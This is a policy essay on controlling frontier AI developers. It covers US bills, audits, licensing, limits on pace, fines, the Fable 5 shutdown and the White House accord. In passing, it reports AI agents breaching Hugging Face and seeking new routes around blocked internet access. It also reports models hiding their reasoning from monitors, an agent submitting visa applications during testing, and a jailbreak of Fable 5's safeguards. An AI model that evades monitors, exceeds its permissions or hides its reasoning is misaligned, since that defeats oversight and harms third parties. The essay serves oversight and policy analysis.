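The other reading is that these incidents are failures of a young technology and that engineers are fixing them. Two Comet airliners, among the first passenger jets, broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and what they learned made later jets safer. OpenAI likewise published a detailed report and invited outside experts to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised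 OpenAI's cooperation.

Some of the causes were also ordinary. OpenAI had not switched on its reasoning monitors for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

These are good reasons to think that OpenAI could have prevented this incident, but weaker reasons to think that it can prevent the next one. OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the July incident, so testing them on that incident overstates how well they would work on a new one. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are really doing, which Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes avoid. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents run in huge numbers.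 If 1% of runs would otherwise cause trouble, the improved set-up would still leave about 100 such runs in every million.

The comparison with aircraft also has an important limit because AI agents, unlike strengthened metal, can look for a way around a fix. Agents trying to get internet access looked for another route when OpenAI closed the first.

### The incidents nobody notices

Incident counts include only the incidents that someone detected. If developers know of ten incidents and their monitoring catches 90% of all incidents, the true number is about 11. If it catches 20%, the true number is 50. Better monitoring can therefore raise the count even while the systems get safer, and a count of zero may only mean that nobody looked for incidents.

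The detected cases are probably not typical either. In July the agents crashed a shared system and left more than 17,000 recorded events at Hugging Face. An agent that quietly took one file would be much harder to find. Even so, OpenAI learned of the incidents involving government websites only by reviewing old activity, and Transluce then found cases that OpenAI had not reported.

Two separate searches for incidents can be used to estimate roughly how many both missed, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer finds 12 incidents, an outside group finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The developer has found 4 of the outside group's 10, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all incidents, there are about 30 in total, of which 12 are on neither list. This works only if the searches are independent and every incident is equally easy to find. Both searches would miss well-hidden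 incidents, so the real number would be higher.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate the danger. News reports cover the agent that breaks into a company's systems, but not the many that do their work and stop. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without knowing how many runs there were.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

We can learn more about controlling a superintelligence from cases where today's controls fail than from cases where they work. If a weak system can get past a limit, a stronger one could get past it too. But catching a clumsy system is little evidence that the same people could catch a skilful one, just as a shop that catches many careless shoplifters may never notice a professional.

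A model that can get past a limit will not necessarily try to, however. A more capable model might better understand what its developer wants, and might recognise an impossible task and stop, as OpenAI is now training its models to do. Such a model could also learn to cheat without leaving a trace, and for a while the two kinds of model would look alike from outside.

Developers will also have stronger tools, including AI monitors that can read far more than people can. The human part of the July failure is the most likely to recur. One team saw the warning signs, the people with the power to act did not understand them, and testing resumed. More capable systems will not make organisations better at passing on bad news, and will leave them less time to do it.

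## What a government can require of a developer

OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing last summer, and a regulator outside the company would have known even less. Regulators can still give developers orders, which range from publishing a document to shutting down a system.

The US Congress is considering three bills that together would use most of these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

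| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets safety standards set by the government | The regulator approves the model | No binding federal standards |
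| Direct limits on pace | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

### Training, internal use and release

A rule can apply before a developer trains a model, before its staff start using the model, or before the public gets it. Rules traditionally apply before public release. A House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have made large developers write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A rule at that stage makes sense when the danger comes from customers, such as a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious code.

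But rules on public release don't cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident. A developer barred from selling a model could still use it to build the next one, which is the use that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

Newer proposals therefore call for checks earlier. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others to ask for checks before internal as well as external use. The SAFE AI Act would require these checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further and outlines a law under which companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.

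Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator has to judge the developer's plan. The regulator can ask how large the training run will be, how secure the computers are and how the previous model behaved, but it cannot find out what the new model will do.

### Disclosure and incident reports

The weakest power a government has over a developer is to make it publish how it tests its models and how it handles the risks it finds. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on disclosure and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

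A regulator needs little expertise to require disclosure, which was much of its appeal when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic worried in 2023 and 2024 that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. The company therefore supported disclosure, hoping the evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

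Disclosure fails when a developer leaves out what matters. Amodei has admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside researchers can face the same limit, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its assessment.

A government can require developers to report incidents after they happen, but this depends on the regulator defining what counts as an incident and the developer noticing when one occurs. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a reporting deadline that ran from OpenAI's discovery would not yet have started.

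The regulator could have learned about the agents' message board weeks earlier under a rule that also covered near misses. But such a rule would produce many more reports, and a regulator that gets thousands a month could easily overlook the one that matters, much as OpenAI's leaders did.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

An external audit gives the regulator a second opinion. Amodei proposes that every model trained with more than a set amount of compute must be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could run them under government inspection. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations.

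The regulator then needs to know enough to judge the auditors, which is easier than judging the models. But an auditor that depends on the developer for fees or access has a reason to be lenient, a problem that researchers have measured in other industries. An audit also describes a model only as it was when tested, and the developer may train it further or give it new tools a month later. A model that hides its reasoning from the developer's monitors could also mislead an auditor.

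Embedded evaluators stay inside the company and can follow a model from training to release. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff for this. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require "roughly employee-like access" for evaluators, who would check whether a company's safeguards are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has already begun voluntarily working with some embedded evaluators.

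This is probably the best way to keep a regulator informed, but oversight requires more than noticing problems. OpenAI's own employees saw warning signs in May, and the tests continued. An evaluator in the same position would need to be able to report directly to someone with the power to stop the work. Evaluators may also adopt the developer's views after a year in its offices, particularly if they hope to work there one day.

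### Licensing

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. This would reverse the usual default, in which a product can go on sale unless somebody stops it. OpenAI had already publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft and can ground them. He would let the government block or reverse the release of an AI model, but only over the four risks he lists and with protection against political favouritism. In his newer essay, he extends this power to internal training and use.

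AI testing is less mature than aircraft testing. Engineers understand why wings stay on and can learn from decades of crash investigations. A regulator licensing a frontier model has no settled method for deciding how safe is safe enough, or whether a particular model qualifies. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable. He still supports giving regulators this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

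Even good tests would let some dangerous models through. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, 1 in 20 is dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones. The regulator would license a dangerous model about once every two and a half years. Stricter tests would lower that rate, but would probably also hold back more harmless models.

### Limits on compute and pace

A government can also limit how fast developers advance, regardless of what any single model can do. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address this directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it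 ban fully automated AI research.

Inputs are easier to police than capabilities. An inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, but a limit on capability needs an agreed scale, and none exists. However, better methods get more out of the same chips, so regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit. Lifland prefers limits on the compute companies use for AI research to rules that block models at some level of ability.

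Amodei proposes requiring a developer that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. He calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Two estimates suggest the delay would be modest. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day waiting period to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because research continues with the previous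 model, which is only slightly worse.

In September, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A crude extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. This estimate and Lifland's both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, and a developer could avoid it by splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

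To enforce the wait, a regulator would need to know which model each research team was using and for what. That is nearly impossible to find out from outside the developer, so the proposal depends on evaluators embedded there.

Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

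### Emergency shutdown

The strongest power is to order a developer to switch off a system that is already running. House members proposed a "kill switch" bill in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Representative Sara Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

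An official who gives such an order needs to know within hours that there is an emergency and whose system is causing it. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to call until OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

A shutdown order also has to reach every copy of the model, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights or an agent has copied them elsewhere. People may also hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks rely on, because doing so causes immediate and visible harm, while the harm from leaving it on may still be a forecast.

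### When a fine deters

Most of these powers need a penalty behind them. In the simplest theory of deterrence, a company obeys when the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion, equals about eleven days. Laws already in force set maximum fines of roughly these two sizes.

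Suppose a new model would add a tenth, or $5 billion a year, to the developer's revenue, and the developer can launch it 60 days early by skipping a required test. Leaving costs aside, the developer gains $5 billion × 60/365, or about $820 million.

| Fine | Revenue time needed to pay it | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10.5 minutes | Even certain detection is not enough |
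| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | 11 days | 55% |
| 10% of turnover ($5 billion) | 37 days | 16% |

If the regulator catches only one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $4.1 billion, about 8% of turnover, to be a deterrent. A regulator can therefore strengthen a rule by raising the fine or by detecting more violations, which embedded evaluators help it do. Even a large fine may not deter a developer from violations involving models that never leave the company, because outsiders detect few of them.

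The formula also works only if the gain is an ordinary sum of money. A developer who expects the first company with superintelligence to dominate all the others might consider any fine worth paying. And a fine comes after the violation, which is too late if the result is permanent. In those cases a government needs to block the work or hold executives personally responsible.

### What regulators know, and who writes the rules

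Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, which economists call information asymmetry. Amodei cites the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Limited funding is part of the problem. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A regulator with that budget cannot easily outbid developers for the few people who understand frontier models.

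The government may then rely on the companies' own advice, which is one way regulatory capture begins. Developers are already drafting rules for themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a blueprint that a frontier developer published in June. The developer proposed writing state laws such as California's into federal law and then preventing states from going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, though it included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

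Anthropic circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for far stronger powers and said that federal rules should mainly be a floor. He may have changed his mind, or companies may ask for more in essays than in bills. Legislators should give more weight to the bill than to the essay.

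David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the opposite complaint. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because he thinks it would be too burdensome for Anthropic's smaller rivals. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

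Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that makes $50 billion and half from one that makes $100 million. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. That justifies some rules for small firms, but it doesn't reduce the cost. A better answer is to apply the rules only above a size threshold. Amodei's earlier proposal covers only models above a certain amount of compute, and June's draft placed its duties on large developers, so most of the firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt. Exempting them would mean less scrutiny of the small open-weight models that worry safety advocates.

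Law also moves slowly. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant fraction of its research.

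Congress can shorten the lag by giving an agency broad powers in advance and letting it fill in the details, as the SAFE AI Act does with limits on pace. But wide discretion also makes an agency more valuable to capture.

### Levers outside government

Governments are not the only influence on developers, so claim (c), that only governments can exercise this earlier control, is too strong as a claim about influence in general. It is much closer to the truth as a claim about who can compel an unwilling developer.

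Lawsuits come closest to forcing developers to act, though they too rely on the state's courts. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to watch them more closely. Legislators want to strengthen that incentive. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

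A claim for damages normally needs a victim who has already suffered harm and a defendant who can pay. Liability therefore works for a break-in at Hugging Face, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves no one to sue. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with regulations should not protect a company from being sued. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, usually a sharper critic of Anthropic, agrees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but not enough on its own, because the incentives do not line up.

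Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But they normally set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from superintelligence. An insurer also pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has little reason to care how much worse a disaster might get beyond that.

Investors have had some effect on disclosure, since Anthropic gave its warning about AI-accelerated research in a securities filing. They can also refuse to fund a developer they consider reckless, but they profit from speed and can sell their shares if they become nervous. They have less reason to worry about harm to people outside the company.

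Employees have more influence than either, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals almost always become more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, though the mechanism is plausible. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also publicized their fears about unreleased models through Axios, and Amodei then confirmed part of that reporting. But employees cannot prevent a company from replacing them, and their threats to resign will matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

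Companies can also slow down by choice. Amodei reported that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In Lifland's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

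Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and its rivals don't have to join. Amodei concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

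## Voluntary promises and White House pressure in the United States

Most leading developers are American, but the United States has no federal law that requires them to test a frontier model or withhold it. Since 2023, its government has relied on developers' promises, its own requests, and powers that Congress created for other purposes. Its record shows how far a government can oversee developers without a law written for that purpose.

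### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Among other things, they agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

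In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting software flaws also cover its AI systems. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% across three questions. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points there. This is worrying because a developer cannot recall a model once somebody else has a copy of its weights.

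However, the study scores what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A published policy is also weak evidence that staff follow it. OpenAI had the best score, but in 2026 it didn't switch on its reasoning monitors for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

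Nobody could settle these doubts, because the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since the companies might have done the same things anyway.

The wording was also loose. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built anything better than GPT-4 had promised almost nothing. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and public evidence that companies have kept them, such as a report from each company six months after it signs.

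### An order that developers could decline

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, and promised developers lighter regulation. His administration changed its approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only selected partners use it.

By May, the White House had drafted an order with a 90-day government review before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review as mandatory. AI companies objected that the review would slow them down and help Chinese competitors, who faced no such rule. On May 21, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

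He signed a much weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text, says a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

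The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, was more cautious. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it warned that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. The criteria do look narrow for controlling a superintelligence, since being unusually good at deceiving its overseers or automating AI research would not by itself qualify a model for review.

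Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme not authorized by statute. But the order did not change agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, on Tuesday, June 9. That Friday at 5:21pm, the government ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not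 check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

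Anthropic ran those tests itself, although more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to watch for security risks and fix them, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests more often.

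The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says that the directive was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

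Informal pressure of this kind can cost a developer far more than some fines. In the earlier example, the developer's new model brings in $5 billion a year, so withdrawing it for 19 days would eliminate about $260 million of that revenue, compared with $1 million for the smaller of the two maximum fines. The developer's overall loss would be lower because many customers would switch to its other models.

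Speed is the best argument for this kind of power. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting for proof could have been disastrous, a much worse mistake than a needless 19-day shutdown.

But nobody has published the standard that led to the mistake, so it is hard to learn from, and other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar order. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government should have to send Congress written evidence of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours, and that emergency orders should expire after 30 days unless officials renew them. Fable 5 was back in 19 days, so the expiry date would not have affected it, but written evidence would have made a difference because Anthropic could have contested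 it.

Like rules on public release, the order left most internal use unrestricted. Anthropic said it could keep training new models and its American employees could keep using the existing ones.

The shutdown may also have made developers warier of cooperating. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the shutdown. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used to restrict them. The damaging report in this case came from Amazon, but that may do little to reassure developers deciding how much to tell the government.

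### Approval by request

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model to everyone. At first, only a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government could use it, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

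The administration says its reviews are voluntary, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). No rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen its main rival lose its two newest models in one evening.

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when the legal site Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and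 whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests American models.

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, as he had earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as really creating an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". Conner mainly fears abuse. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. This example is hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily rule it out while the rules are secret.

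The system only partly resembles licensing. It has no published criteria and no way for a company to appeal against a refusal, both of which a good licensing law provides. It is also weaker than licensing because a developer willing to risk retaliation can release its model without asking, so it restrains cautious companies more than reckless ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government punished Anthropic in March for restrictions it thought were too strong, and in June for safeguards it thought were too weak.

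Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

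The Pentagon reasonably does not want to depend on software that might refuse an order during an operation, and it can avoid that by buying from another supplier. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to companies that had their own reasons for choosing its models.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's views, and that the government had made an "empty invocation of national security". She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. It said judges owe the Pentagon more deference on questions of national security.

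The appeals judges disagreed about whether a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to disrupt it. The majority held that the company's motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was targeting deliberate and deceptive sabotage. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since a restriction that a company writes openly into its contract is not much like sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also supports her reading, though CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors.

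Each of the government's actions might be defensible on its own, but together they show that officials can use the same informal power to push a developer towards more safety or less, depending on what they want at the time. An elected government should arguably decide whether a model has limits in war. But if claim (c) is right and only governments can restrain developers, it is a serious problem that in March the government punished a developer that wanted restraint.

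Courts are a slow check on this kind of power. Lin gave her judgment 177 days after the designation. On the same timetable, a challenge to the Fable 5 order would have ended in early December, five months after the government lifted it. Courts can grant emergency relief sooner, but Anthropic chose to negotiate over Fable 5, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider doing the same. Legion, a legal technology firm whose Canadian staff had lost access to the models, did go to court. If developers always settle, no court will decide how far the Commerce Department's power over AI models extends.

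### A "morally binding" accord

After the summer's incidents, the White House returned to voluntary promises. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

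The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

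Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders find it very hard to understand such complex models. This information asymmetry is real, and it is one reason Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, could see the accord as a positive step while warning that it left questions unanswered. But companies do not always act on what their own staff know. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

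In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

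The September accord had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
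| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. By New Year's Day, a journalist could ask each company for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap. The audits are much less certain, because the companies have not agreed on a date for finishing them. The auditors will also be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal, so a company could pass its audit by setting low ones. Each company also hires its own auditor, which risks making the auditor lenient.

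A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. It might still meet the deadlines for fear that the government would issue an export order or take away a contract. But the government could do either to a company that had kept all its promises, so the threat gives developers a stronger reason to stay on good terms with officials than to make their models safer.

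## How binding laws on technology companies have been enforced

For well over a decade, regulators have used fines and court orders against technology companies that broke the law. The White House accord, by contrast, sets no penalty for companies that break it. Laws on frontier models are so new that older privacy and competition cases are better evidence of what happens when a large company breaks a rule and then fights the regulator.

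### Facebook's two orders

In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, finalised an order against Facebook (now Meta). The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook paid no fine, but it promised to describe its privacy practices honestly, run a privacy programme and pay an outside assessor to check it every two years for 20 years.

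The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, missed the best-known failure. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, but PwC still concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers exposed the affair.

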